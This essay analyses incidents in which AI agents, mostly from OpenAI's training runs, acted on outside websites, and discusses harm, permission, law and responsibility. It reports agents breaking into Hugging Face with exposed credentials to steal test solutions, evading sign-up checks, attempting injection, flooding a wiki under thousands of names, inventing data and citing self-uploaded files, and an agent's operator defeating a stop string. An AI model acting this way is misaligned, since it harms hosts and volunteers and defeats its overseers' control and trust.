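The intrusion at Hugging Face in July remains the most severe case OpenAI has identified. The agents involved were taking tests of hacking ability, unlike the ones looking up statistics. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. On 10 July, after agents had found a way onto the internet, one of them found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The agents used these along with software flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging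 Face*. They were looking for the solutions to their test and took them from a production database. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over five days. Most attempts failed, but the agents still gained administrative access to internal systems and reached some source code. They accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered its public models.

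### Sorting the cases

On 25 September OpenAI divided the activity it had found into five categories, which MeriTalk lists. OpenAI did not name most of the sites in its published examples, so matching the categories to known cases takes some inference.

| OpenAI's category | What the agent does | Cases that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Gets around a barrier such as a login, a paywall or a limit on requests | The Medicare portal; the UN site's rule on requests; accounts created on RubyGems by evading its email check |
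| Exposed credentials | Uses a password or key that someone left in public view | Hugging Face; a key that a model found while looking up earnings in a California county |
| Query or command injection | Enters text that the site's server runs as an instruction | Code run on RubyDoc; the failed attempt at the University of New Mexico |
| Access to runtime internals | Reaches parts of a running service meant for internal use | Possibly the Census Bureau data |
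| Agent spam | Posts material that may have to be cleaned up | DseWiki; the RubyGems packages; SEC data reposted elsewhere |

The California case comes from a set of disclosures that OpenAI made in mid-September, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The key didn't give the model the figures it needed, so it made some up and presented them as real data. In another of the disclosures, a model had correctly worked out a list of large lakes, but the instructions asked for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This would count as agent spam, though on a much smaller scale than what happened on DseWiki.

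The categories describe techniques, which helps an engineer close the gap an agent used but is less useful for judging what happened to the host. RubyGems appears under three headings, so adding up the cases in each would count it three times. A failed probe and a successful break-in can share a heading. The attempted theft of RubyGems keys doesn't belong under exposed credentials, because those keys were secret, while the UN's key was in public view but was never meant to be secret. OpenAI allows for cases like the UN's, saying that some of the organisations it notifies may conclude that the information was public on purpose.

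Heavy reading fits OpenAI's five categories worst of all. An agent that queries the Wikidata Query Service bypasses no login, uses nobody's password and leaves nothing to clean up, and the service exists to answer queries. A few hundred thousand queries may still have helped to take part of it offline, which none of the categories covers. OpenAI's rules for notifying third parties do cover it, since they include cases where its models "may have impaired the availability of an online service", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*. The company could therefore have reason to notify a host about an incident outside its five categories.

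OpenAI treats mass requests as less severe and is reviewing the most serious incidents first, according to Infobae. That order is sensible for a backlog that includes Hugging Face. But at Wikimedia, the mass read requests are the only activity that may have affected ordinary users. The attempts to break into Etherpad sound much worse, but they failed.

Gândul reports that OpenAI has also identified at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the company accepts that this consent didn't cover what the agents did. The term "agent spam" describes the posting, but the user whose image was taken has more to complain about than the host who has to delete it.

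### Why the cases can't be used to rank developers

Almost every case here involves OpenAI, partly because people went looking for OpenAI. The volunteers who followed up the DseWiki story looked for more of the same agents, as did Wikimedia, and OpenAI has been searching its own records. Another developer's agents, using bland account names, could have done similar things without anyone noticing. Several other companies have disclosed incidents too, including breaches during outside evaluations of their models. Thezvi relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are jointly examining tens of thousands of security incidents. We therefore can't judge from the published cases whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors'.

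Outsiders could also find only activity that had left a public trace. Old wikis keep their page histories, RubyGems packages are public, and urlquery publishes many of its scans. Cable and colleagues note that private scans, or attempts made by some other route, would not show up in their data. Most website owners keep their access logs private, and an owner who sees a burst of odd requests has no particular reason to suspect an AI training run.

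OpenAI can see much more but has published only part of it. It expects its review to take months, and it generally withholds identifying details to protect the hosts it has notified. The company says most cases so far were low severity, with little or no verifiable impact on the third party's service. This is plausible, given how many of the known attempts failed. But often only the host can tell whether a server slowed down or a volunteer spent an evening deleting pages.

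Even a complete list would be hard to count, because DseWiki could be counted as one incident or 17,000 edits, and the UN site as one incident or 16,500 scans. Greig mentions researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had scraped more than 50 organisations' websites over six months, which could also be counted as one incident or more than 50. Nobody has published how many runs used the live web without causing trouble, so it is impossible to calculate how likely any one run was to end up on someone else's server.

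## What counts as harm when a site is open and nothing is stolen

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't measure how much harm each one did. In most of them the agents wanted public information, and on DseWiki they wrote on pages that anyone may edit. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished setting back a person's interests from violating their rights. The distinction is useful here because an agent can set back a host's interests without breaking any rule. An agent's run harms a host or its users if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

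An AI agent can harm the host of an open site in five ways without stealing anything. The host spends time cleaning up, its servers slow down or fail, its content becomes less reliable, its systems become easier to attack later, or it has to work out who was responsible. Reasonable measurements exist only for the first two.

### Clean-up labour

According to Business Today (2026), DseWiki's moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, spending at least a few minutes each evening and tens of hours in total. Even twenty hours over 42 evenings would average almost half an hour per evening, so "a few minutes" must describe the lightest evenings.

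Business Today also reports that, over five days in June, agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. At those rates, 1,500 pages remain when the agents stop, and the moderator needs fifteen more days to delete them. In general, if agents create *c* pages a day for *t* days and a moderator deletes *d* a day, the backlog is *t*(*c* − *d*) pages and takes *t*(*c*/*d* − 1) days to clear. Here, each day of agent activity leaves three further days of deleting, and would leave seven if the agents doubled their output.

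This calculation is only an illustration. The article by Seetharaman and Satter gives neither rate, and Leitner hasn't publicly confirmed either one. The five days supposedly began on 19 June, but the agents stopped on 22 June. Three days at the same rates would leave 900 pages, or nine days of work. According to Business Today, the real clean-up went on for another five weeks, longer than either estimate. The moderator probably had an older backlog, or deleted fewer pages a day once the agents had stopped.

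### Load and outages

The best-documented overload is the May 2026 outage of the Wikidata Query Service, although it's unclear how much agents contributed. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's incident report. The outage lasted almost 95 hours, from 7 to 11 May. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers answered from data more than 20 hours old.

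Engineers explained the mechanism in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a task on Wikimedia's public tracker, Phabricator. Scrapers, programs that download data in bulk, sent more queries than the search tool's database could handle. The database began refusing requests, including those from the program that keeps its copy of Wikidata up to date. As the copy fell behind, a safeguard slowed down requests to Wikidata itself.

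The engineers blamed "aggressive scrapers" for the outage and didn't name OpenAI, and the Foundation's totals for OpenAI's agents don't show how much those agents contributed. If the agents sent 500,000 queries, the rate would be about eleven a minute spread evenly over May, but almost ninety a minute if they were all sent during the outage. A complicated query can also occupy a database for much longer than a simple one.

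The service was also fragile. Novaknown notes that it runs on Blazegraph, a database program abandoned in 2018, and that scrapers had already taken the service down completely in January. The same queries might not have affected a sturdier service. That affects how much blame the agents deserve, but users who couldn't get an answer were worse off either way.

### Ordinary crawling and the agents' share

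The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024 and accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. Heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* specifies that the increase came from downloads of multimedia files, which the Foundation attributed to scrapers collecting material to train AI. Scrapers take more resources to serve because they open everything, including files that people rarely view. A website can keep copies of popular files ready for quick delivery, but it has to fetch rarely viewed ones from its central servers.

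Watson's *KI-Agenten attackierten heimlich Wikipedia* mistakenly gives the 65% as the bots' share of all traffic. Both figures cover every kind of bot, and the Foundation published them before the agents' activity in spring 2026, so neither measures what OpenAI's agents cost Wikimedia. The Foundation hasn't given a separate figure for that.

Smaller hosts have the same problem with crawlers. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database that runs on the same software as Wikidata. By the end of September 2025, its modest server was receiving about a million requests a day and kept timing out and needing reboots. OpenAI's page-fetching tool sent DseWiki about 12,700 requests a day in June, roughly an eightieth as many. Ordinary crawling can burden a small site far more than the agents' reading burdened DseWiki. Keeping every unauthorised agent off the web would probably leave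 most of the load from crawlers in place.

### Corrupted content and exposure to later attack

Agents corrupt a site's content when they make it less safe to rely on. The clearest example is the invented homicide tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, because the police can't assume that a tip is false. On Wikimedia's sites, the agents changed nothing that general readers see. Most of the posts on DseWiki were too strange for a reader to mistake them for articles about programming. The false administrator account was worse, since readers of a wiki partly judge an edit by the name next to it. We can't tell from these incidents how many false statements agents left on public sites.

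Agents can also make a later attack more likely. According to collusion.wiki, agents on DseWiki attempted cross-site scripting, which plants code in a page to run in the next visitor's browser. They also posted their techniques where anyone could read them. On RubyGems, the flaw that agents tried to exploit in May stayed open until July. The agents didn't create the flaw, but they wrote a method for exploiting it that someone else might have found and copied.

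In principle, the size of this harm is the increase in the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. Nobody has a good estimate of either, and no one has reported a later attack that used what the agents left behind. We should count it as a real risk but be wary of any figure for its size.

### The cost of finding out who did it

A host can spend days investigating and find no damage. The May outage shows why investigations take so long. Wikimedia's engineers based their first traffic limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests across all its projects. A scraper that sent a thousand very demanding queries would appear in that sample only about eight times. The engineers missed one scraper this way, and the outage continued over the weekend until they read the query service's own logs on Monday. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025)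 describes an earlier overload in which the engineers' usual tools also showed no obvious culprit.

This uncertainty also harms other users. The limits that Wikimedia set in May affected legitimate users too. Novaknown reports that an emergency block during the January outage stopped someone whose program made just two requests an hour.

Outsiders did much of the work of tracing OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, Reuters examined findings from six researchers and groups for its article of 9 September, and three of the six shared theirs privately. Axios describes some of the people searching for further sites as volunteers. There is no public total of their hours. OpenAI ran the agents and has their records, so it could have identified them with far less work.

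### Hard cases

Nearly all the edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents were tests on practice pages. Nobody relies on those pages, so the edits did almost no harm to content. But the Foundation still had to find them and check what else the same agents had done. Most of that work would have been unnecessary if the agents had identified themselves. A test edit can also be a warning. Agents were trying to edit other wikis on 11 May, thirteen days before they first saved anything on DseWiki.

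People have edited DseWiki about twenty times in ten years, so it is open to question whether posts can harm it. (Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten* calls it a popular portal, which is hard to reconcile with so few edits.) A wiki can still be useful as an archive after people stop writing for it. The agents made about 850 times as many edits in six weeks as people had made in a decade, so anyone looking through the recent changes would have seen little else. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* reports that Leitner put a notice about the heavy agent activity on the front page. The wiki had so few readers that the harm to them was small, but this did not reduce the moderator's work, and there were fewer people to share it.

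Harm is harder to judge when an edit is accurate. TomWikiAssist, an agent apparently based on Anthropic's Claude, edited Wikipedia for weeks without the approval that bots need. After editors blocked it, a March post on the agent's blog accepted that the ban followed the rules but described its edits as "cited and accurate", according to Gizmodo.

If the description is true, readers gained from the edits, but editors still had to check them, because a plausible mistake looks the same as an accurate edit until someone opens the source. An edit does more good than harm when its value to readers exceeds the burden of checking it, but that burden falls on volunteers. Approval reduces the burden because editors can examine a sample of a bot's work in advance and then check it less often. They can't do this with an undisclosed agent.

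TomWikiAssist also took up more of the editors' time. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that one editor silenced the agent with a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and that another blocked its account and came back within a week to ask what it had been for.

If a thousand agents each obey a site's limit of one request per second, together they can send a thousand requests a second without any of them breaking the rule. Museum-digital, a platform for museum collections, usually receives 10 to 30 requests a second. It had its most unstable week in about four years when scraping pushed that to between 500 and 700, though a second problem contributed.

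The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases a victim's pain imperceptibly, and the victim ends up in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts. The agents are an easier case because a single operator decided to run all thousand. We should look at the total effect of the operator's agents, which a limit on each agent doesn't control.

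### Is the harm trivial?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the harm is small. A wiki keeps its old versions, so a moderator can undo an edit in seconds. The query service recovered. Open sites got plenty of spam before AI agents existed, and Wikimedia would have a traffic problem even without OpenAI's agents. Watson considers the limited damage at Wikimedia good news. If we value thirty hours of a moderator's time at 50 euros an hour, the cost to DseWiki is 1,500 euros.

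This is a fair judgement of most single edits, and calling a test on a practice page an attack makes the serious cases harder to see. It is much less fair for whole runs. Undoing the edits restores the pages, but the volunteer has still lost an evening. Valuing that time at a market wage also understates what the wiki could lose. Volunteers do this work because they care about the site, and they can stop whenever it becomes a nightly chore. A nearly dormant wiki may then be unable to find another moderator, whereas a company can hire a replacement.

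Small harms also add up across hosts. If a hundred hosts each lost thirty hours, the total would be 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Most hosts probably lost far less than DseWiki did, so the actual total may be much lower. OpenAI said that most cases were of low severity, but a hundred minor cases can still add up to a large total.

The remaining worry is loss of trust, which has the least evidence behind it but may matter most. Open editing depends on hosts' willingness to let strangers edit, and after a flood of agent posts, a host may require registration or stop accepting edits. Overloaded sites already defend themselves against crawlers, and Semlab describes sending traffic through an outside filtering service as the common solution. Such barriers can block people as well as bots.

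### What erodes when outsiders ignore the rules

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that a pasture open to all ends in ruin, because each herder gains by adding another animal while all the herders share the damage. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined fisheries, mountain pastures and irrigation systems that had avoided ruin, some of them for centuries. Their users had typically made their own rules and could easily monitor one another. They punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. They were willing to follow the rules as long as they believed that most others did too.

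A wiki's scarce resources are server capacity and volunteers' time. Editors write the rules, volunteers watch for violations, and users usually get a warning before a block. But warnings and blocks only work on someone who keeps the same identity. The agents on DseWiki used more than 3,700 names, so blocking one name would have left them free to continue under the others.

If Ostrom is right, the damage can outlast the clean-up. Someone who got a bot approved on Wikipedia may reasonably wonder why they bothered, when a large company's agents edited without asking. If enough people stop following the rules willingly, volunteers who are already short of time will have to spend more of it on enforcement. Nobody has yet measured such a decline in compliance on the affected wikis.

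The comparison has limits. Ostrom concentrated on communities of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource for their income. Wikipedia is far larger, and most of its readers never help maintain it. It has survived 25 years of vandalism, but small wikis have fewer resources for recovering from damage.

AI developers also have a stake in public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation says Wikipedia is among the highest-quality datasets used to train language models. Developers use it without helping to maintain it, but they too lose if the people who maintain it give up.

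## When an agent's edit or request is unauthorised

Whether an agent had permission is separate from whether it caused harm. An agent can break a site's rules without harming anyone, and it can help overload a server with requests the site permits. Arguments about permission get confused because people use "allowed" in four different senses.

### Four senses of permission

In the technical sense, visitors are authorised to do whatever the site's software accepts. DseWiki's software saved the agents' edits, so the agents were authorised in this sense. They got around a read-only restriction to make the edits, but the restriction was OpenAI's, not the wiki's.

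A site also has rules about who may do what. Some are written, like Wikipedia's rule on bots, and others are customs that regular users pick up. Software rarely enforces these rules in full, so anyone can paste an advertisement into a wiki that bans advertising.

Sites use machine-readable signals to make requests of programs. The best known is robots.txt, a text file in which site owners ask automated visitors to stay out of parts of a site. Under the 2022 standard for these files, they are not a form of access authorisation, so whoever runs the program decides whether to comply. A program can also send the site a line of text identifying itself. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to do at least this, so that site owners can easily recognise agents and choose how to deal with them.

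Lastly, whether an act is legally authorised depends on the country. A host controls its software, rules and signals, but legislators and judges decide which of these have legal force.

On a bank's website, the four senses of "unauthorised" mostly agree. The login page keeps strangers out, the bank's rules forbid them to enter, and the law punishes them if they do. Wikis separate the four senses on purpose. Their software accepts almost any edit, because the people who run them would rather undo bad edits than screen every visitor. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that the host wanted it.

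### Wikipedia's bot policy

Wikipedia's bot policy covers automated editing of the English edition. An operator who follows it goes through these steps:

1. The operator discloses the bot by giving it a separate account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies the operator.
2. The operator files a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, with links to discussions showing that other editors want it done.
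3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with experience of bots, typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. The group approves the task if the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste resources and has the community's support. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
5. Administrators may block any account that runs automated tasks without approval or outside the terms of its approval.

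An administrator can block an unapproved bot without showing that its edits were bad. The policy quotes an editor who compares running a bot without approval to driving without a licence, which can get people in trouble even if they drive well.

An agent's edits can be unauthorised even if it makes them slowly. On Wikipedia, a bot may by custom make up to twenty edits a minute without special approval for its speed. In their busiest week on DseWiki, OpenAI's agents together averaged little more than one edit a minute. On Wikipedia, they would have been well within the usual speed limit but would still have broken the policy, because nobody had approved them.

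The policy lets operators make a very small number of infrequent test edits on practice pages without approval. This exception complicates the Wikimedia Foundation's description of the activity by OpenAI's agents as "unauthorized", since almost all of their edits were tests on such pages. The exception wouldn't have covered the changes to the citation tool, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have covered the test edits, because the Foundation's findings don't give the number of edits or name the wikis involved.

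### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent, edited Wikipedia in March 2026. Its operator, the chief technology officer of a financial firm, deployed it because he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. The agent disclosed that it was an AI agent only after volunteers who review new articles flagged its writing on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian. It then added a note to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work, although the bot policy assigns that responsibility to the operator.

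IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia blocked the agent for creating articles without approval. Disclosure had come late and there had been no approved trial, so blocking was the only step that worked as intended. The block was incomplete at first because blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. The agent used its page to accuse an editor of incivility and harassment, and then lost access to that page too.

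A machine-readable refusal works only as long as the agent's operator allows it to. The string of characters that had stopped the agent was one such refusal, but it failed when another editor tried it. That editor later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts.

Wikipedia's policy defines bots mainly by the lack of human decisions, so an agent needs approval even if it works at a human pace, as this one did. The Wikipedian sees a gap in the rules because editors wrote them with fast bots in mind, but the bigger gap is in detection. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which was disguising its traffic as coming from home internet connections and ignoring warnings.

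An agent that followed every step would still have trouble getting approval to write articles. In March, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline that bans text generated by language models from new and existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. The previous guideline banned only generating whole new articles. Jimmy Wales said Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough" (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

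### American law and the closed gate

Breaking Wikipedia's bot policy is not in itself a crime. The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To sue under its central provision, a host must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Most computers on the internet count as protected.

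In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department forbade using the database for that purpose. The Supreme Court decided that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the database was open to him and his reason for using it didn't matter. The Court described the test as whether the gates were up or down, but left open whether a contract or written policy can be a gate or only a technical barrier can.

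The following year the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this idea to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and carried on after LinkedIn told it to stop. In a preliminary ruling, the court thought this probably wasn't access "without authorization", because a page that anyone can open has no gate.

In 2016, however, the same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The two rulings are consistent if a host can withdraw permission by letter for pages behind a login but not for pages open to everyone. Neither case involved editing a page that the public is invited to edit.

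### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big case about agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's Assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out, but Perplexity chose not to have it identify itself in the way that would have let Amazon block it.

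On 9 March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and, relying on the Power Ventures ruling, banned Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Smith also reasoned that access means entering the computer, and that Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. Smith therefore concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

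Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court never decided whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Smith also left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the other computer. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a comment on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that at some undefined point a provider does enough to count as the one acting.

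OpenAI itself was probably the party accessing DseWiki, because it had no customer there who could count as the user. It set the task, ran the agents and rented the machines that contacted the wiki. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was the one using it, so a ruling that protected Perplexity would do little to help OpenAI on the question of access.

A claim under the CFAA would still face other obstacles. The wiki was open to the public. Thirty hours of a moderator's time, at the 50 euros an hour assumed earlier, would fall well short of $5,000 without other costs. The claim would also require OpenAI to have acted intentionally. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts told Bloomberg intent is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do something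 that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under current law.

### Britain, Germany and Austria

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, authorisation depends much more on the owner's consent. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it hasn't consented, whether or not there is a barrier. The Act also covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. For both offences, though, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the access or act was unauthorised. A developer whose staff didn't know its agents were editing a wiki would lack that knowledge. Awkwardly, this makes a developer that watches its agents closely easier to convict than one that doesn't.

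Germany's criminal code has separate offences for accessing data and changing it. Section 202a makes it a crime to gain access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection, so accessing unprotected data is not an offence under that section, however clearly the owner objects. Section 303a makes it a crime to unlawfully delete, suppress or alter data, whether or not the data is protected. Overwriting somebody's article could qualify, but adding a new page might not, since it leaves the existing data unchanged. Under section 303b, flooding a system with data is a crime if it seriously disrupts data processing of substantial importance to someone else and the sender intends to cause them a disadvantage.

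These German offences all require intent. For altering data, a person meets that requirement if they saw the result as possible and accepted it, which is easier to prove than the knowledge required in Britain.

German law may not apply to DseWiki, because the wiki's language doesn't determine which country's law governs it. Leitner lives in Austria, which has similar offences, including an access offence that also requires overcoming a security measure.

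### Five cases

The table takes five acts through all four senses. The legal column gives likely results, since few courts have dealt with agents.

| Act | Software | Site's rules | Signals to programs | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects a misspelt place name on a wiki | Accepts it | Allow it | Don't concern people | Authorised |
| An unapproved agent makes the same correction | Accepts it | Forbid it on English Wikipedia; a small wiki may have no rule | May ask programs to stay away | Probably no offence in the US or Germany; in Britain it depends on consent and knowledge |
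| An agent uses a wiki page as a notepad | Accepts it | Usually outside the wiki's purpose | As above | Unclear |
| Edits continue after a moderator deletes them | Accepts them until someone adds a block | Against the moderator's evident wishes | Deletion isn't a standard signal | Strongest in Britain, once the operator knows |
| An agent logs in with a password left in public | Accepts it | Forbid it almost everywhere | The login page shows that access is limited | Probably unauthorised in all three countries, but a crime only with the required intent or knowledge |

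The software accepts all five acts, so we can't use technical permission to tell the good ones from the bad. The site's rules can help, as with the spelling correction. Wikipedia's bot policy lists correcting spelling among the changes that unsupervised bots shouldn't make, because a program can easily "correct" something that was right. A bot may also repeat the mistake on thousands of pages, while a person would spoil only one.

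Whether using a page as a notepad is acceptable depends on what the page is for. The agents that took notes on Wikimedia's public Etherpad were using a note-taking tool, although the Foundation provides it for its community. On DseWiki, agents did something similar on pages meant for articles about programming.

A deletion is harder to interpret. On a wiki it can mean only that someone disliked the text, and many well-meaning editors try again with a better version, but hundreds of deletions of the same kind of page amount to a refusal. At least one agent took the deletions into account on 19 June, when it named a backup page so that the moderator would reach it last. But the British offences depend on what a person knew. Someone at OpenAI was reading the wiki from 21 June, so the edits of 1 and 2 July are harder to excuse than those of May. It would still matter whether the people responsible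 for the July run knew what their colleagues had seen.

A password that someone has left in public is still a barrier. In 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer 3,000 euros under section 202a for opening a company's database with a readable password he had found in its software. By the same reasoning, the credentials that OpenAI's agents found online did not give them permission to enter Hugging Face. The UN statistics site's access key is different because the site gives it to every visitor, so it doesn't keep anyone out.

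### Is an open edit button consent?

A developer could defend its agents' posts on a wiki with the following argument:

1. A host who lets anyone save an edit consents to edits by anyone.
2. "Anyone" includes a company that edits by means of an agent.
3. Consent to editing covers whatever the editor chooses to save.
4. The host did not withdraw its consent.
5. So the host authorised the agents' edits.

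Wiki operators provide an edit button deliberately, unlike a company that leaves a database unprotected by mistake, so it is hard to deny that they consent to editing in some sense. If editing without individual permission were always unauthorised, nearly everyone who has fixed a typo on Wikipedia would have acted without authorisation.

Whether "anyone" includes a company's agents depends on the site. On the English Wikipedia it doesn't, because the bot policy requires approval first. On a small wiki with no rule about bots, the developer has a better case that its agents were allowed. DseWiki's founders could hardly have had language-model agents in mind 25 years ago, but they didn't prohibit them, and they left the wiki open to all other strangers.

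A wiki host's consent to edits doesn't cover everything an editor might save. The host invites people to take part in a project, such as an encyclopedia or a guide for programmers. Someone who stores pieces of a dataset about American colleges there is using the host's server for their own project. The host could object even if the contents were harmless, because it agreed only to receive contributions to its project.

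The English High Court accepted a similar limit in *DPP v Lennon* (2006). Lennon, a teenager, had sent his former employer about five million emails. He argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The court agreed that consent is implied but held that it doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate with its owner. The judges compared the company to a householder who accepts post but hasn't agreed to have the letterbox choked with rubbish. The case is only partly comparable to that of the agents, because Lennon wanted to cause disruption and nobody has shown that the agents did.

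The developer can reply that wikis have always put up with edits that don't serve the project, such as jokes, software tests and political arguments. If every such edit fell outside the host's consent, a child who wrote a rude word on a wiki could be a computer criminal. This is a good reason to keep criminal law narrow, but a much weaker reason to think that the host agreed to the agent's edits. A moderator who deletes the rude word and moves on has tolerated the child without consenting to thousands of automated posts.

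The claim that DseWiki never withdrew its consent is also doubtful. Its moderator began deleting the agents' posts on 2 June, before most of them had appeared. No one sent OpenAI a letter like the one Power Ventures received, but the moderator couldn't have known whom to write to. A developer can't fairly rely on the lack of an objection when its agents edited under thousands of invented names.

The argument therefore fails for the notepad pages and for most of the later edits, though it may succeed for an occasional useful correction on a wiki with no rule against bots. How far the law should enforce that limit is harder to settle. Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support a host like Amazon that has clearly stated its wishes, but he also expects that hosts would then claim too much, and ordinary visitors would have to check whether they may open each site. Requiring consent only for automated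 writing would avoid most of that risk, because people could still browse and edit as they do now.

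## Who is responsible for an act that nobody ordered

Even when an agent's edit is clearly unauthorised, it can be hard to decide who is responsible for it. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". As far as anyone has shown, nobody at the company told an agent to write anything on DseWiki either.

### Blame, liability and repair

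People who argue about responsibility for agents often mean different things by the word. Someone is causally responsible for an event if it wouldn't have happened without something they did. OpenAI is causally responsible for the posts on DseWiki because it launched the run, but the people who founded the wiki are too, so we need more than causal responsibility to decide whom to hold to account.

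Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It normally requires that a person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility depends on what a court may order. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving without having done anything wrong, and someone who deserves blame may not be legally liable. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agrees that agents' actions aren't independent of their creators but thinks American hacking law is poorly equipped to deal with them because it requires intent.

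A person can also owe repair without deserving blame. In a 1978 essay, Feinberg imagined a backpacker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the backpacker, but most think the backpacker owes the owner for the furniture. DseWiki's moderator could likewise be owed help with the clean-up even if nobody at OpenAI did anything blameworthy.

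The Wikimedia Foundation wants OpenAI to acknowledge a responsibility to monitor and prevent such behaviour, and it thinks the companies that profit from agents "must directly help avoid and repair damage they can do".

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over both control of the machine and responsibility for it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle exploded.

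Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on experience that neither party chose. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. It also couldn't have prevented all such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

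Applied to DseWiki, the argument goes like this:

1. People answer for an act only if they could foresee and control it.
2. No one could foresee that the agents would turn a dormant German wiki into a message board.
3. No one controlled the agents while they did it.
4. So no one answers for it.

The first premise is plausible as a claim about blame, but much less so as a claim about who should repair the damage. It would be unfair to resent a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning. But if a quarry company blasts as carefully as it can and still cracks a neighbour's window, it should pay for the window because it chose a risky activity for its own profit. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this difference easy to miss.

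One of his examples also supports his argument better than DseWiki would. He says that when a Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society bears the cost. That seems fair because taxpayers sent the rover, but the wiki's moderator had no stake in OpenAI's run.

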